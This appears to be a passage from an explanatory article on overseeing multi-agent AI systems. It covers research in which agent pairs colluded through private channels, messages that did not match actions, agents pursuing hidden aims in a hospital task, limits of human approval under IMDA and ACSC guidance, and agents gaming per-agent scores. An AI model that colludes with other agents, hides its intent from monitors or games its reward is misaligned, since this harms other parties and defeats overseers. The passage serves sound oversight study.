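When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward, the pair's advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models tested. Without that instruction, it rose for 11. Nakamura and colleagues call this second result "unprompted collusion", but the evidence is weak. If the private channel had no effect, chance would still raise the advantage for about half the models, and for 11 or more about one time in three. The channel also gave the pair more room to coordinate, which could help them without any intention to harm the others.

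Agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Without the instruction, the rating for collusion rose by at least a point for only two models, and across models it had little relation to the pair's advantage. Some agents planned to collude and then didn't, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. An overseer who only reads messages, or only measures results, will miss some cases.

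In the hospital version of the task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved hidden aims more reliably than groups without it, so the researchers recommend watching such agents more closely. They also found that auditing private messages and checking agents' claims against shared records significantly reduced collusion. But the researchers knew the best possible result for these tasks and which agents might collude, while someone overseeing a real team may know neither.

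### Is human approval enough?

Some of these tests are expensive, and there is a reasonable case for skipping them. If every agent has narrow permissions, a named person answers for its actions, and someone approves anything irreversible, most faults will do little damage, whichever agent caused them. IMDA's framework takes much of this approach. It holds organisations and people responsible for what their agents do, and calls for human approval before actions such as making payments or permanently deleting data.

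This argument is strong for actions that are rare and easy to judge, but weaker when a fault builds up over many steps that each look harmless. A person approving the booking page would see a favourable review and code that matched its specification, and would probably approve it too. The ACSC describes a similar case in which a chain of agents wrongly approves a payment. Each agent had a limited job and the logs were scattered, so nobody could easily tell which decision caused the error, and a named person could take responsibility for the payment without knowing how to prevent another mistake like it.

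Approval also takes time. If 100 agents each ask for approval ten times a day and each request takes two minutes to check, the checking would occupy more than four people full-time. IMDA acknowledges that continuously overseeing everything is impractical at scale, and that people come to trust a system too much when it has usually been right. It recommends auditing the approvals, which an overseer could do by including a few requests that should be refused.

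Both sets of guidance recommend checks beyond approval. The ACSC guidance recommends agreement among several agents for moderate-stakes decisions, and both agent agreement and human approval for high-stakes ones. However, agreement among copies of one model adds less assurance than it seems to. IMDA's framework also calls for testing the multi-agent system as a whole, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

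Holding each agent to account can do harm if it means rewarding the most visible contributions. Balch's robots all became forwards when only the one nearest the ball received the reward. Similarly, a reviewer scored on how many problems it reports has an incentive to object to good code, and a planner scored on plan length has an incentive to pad its plans. In the earlier example, the coder's work is sound in 95% of jobs, so a good reviewer usually has nothing to correct and may look idle. The reviewer's score should depend on how many planted faults it catches and how often it approves code that has no faults.
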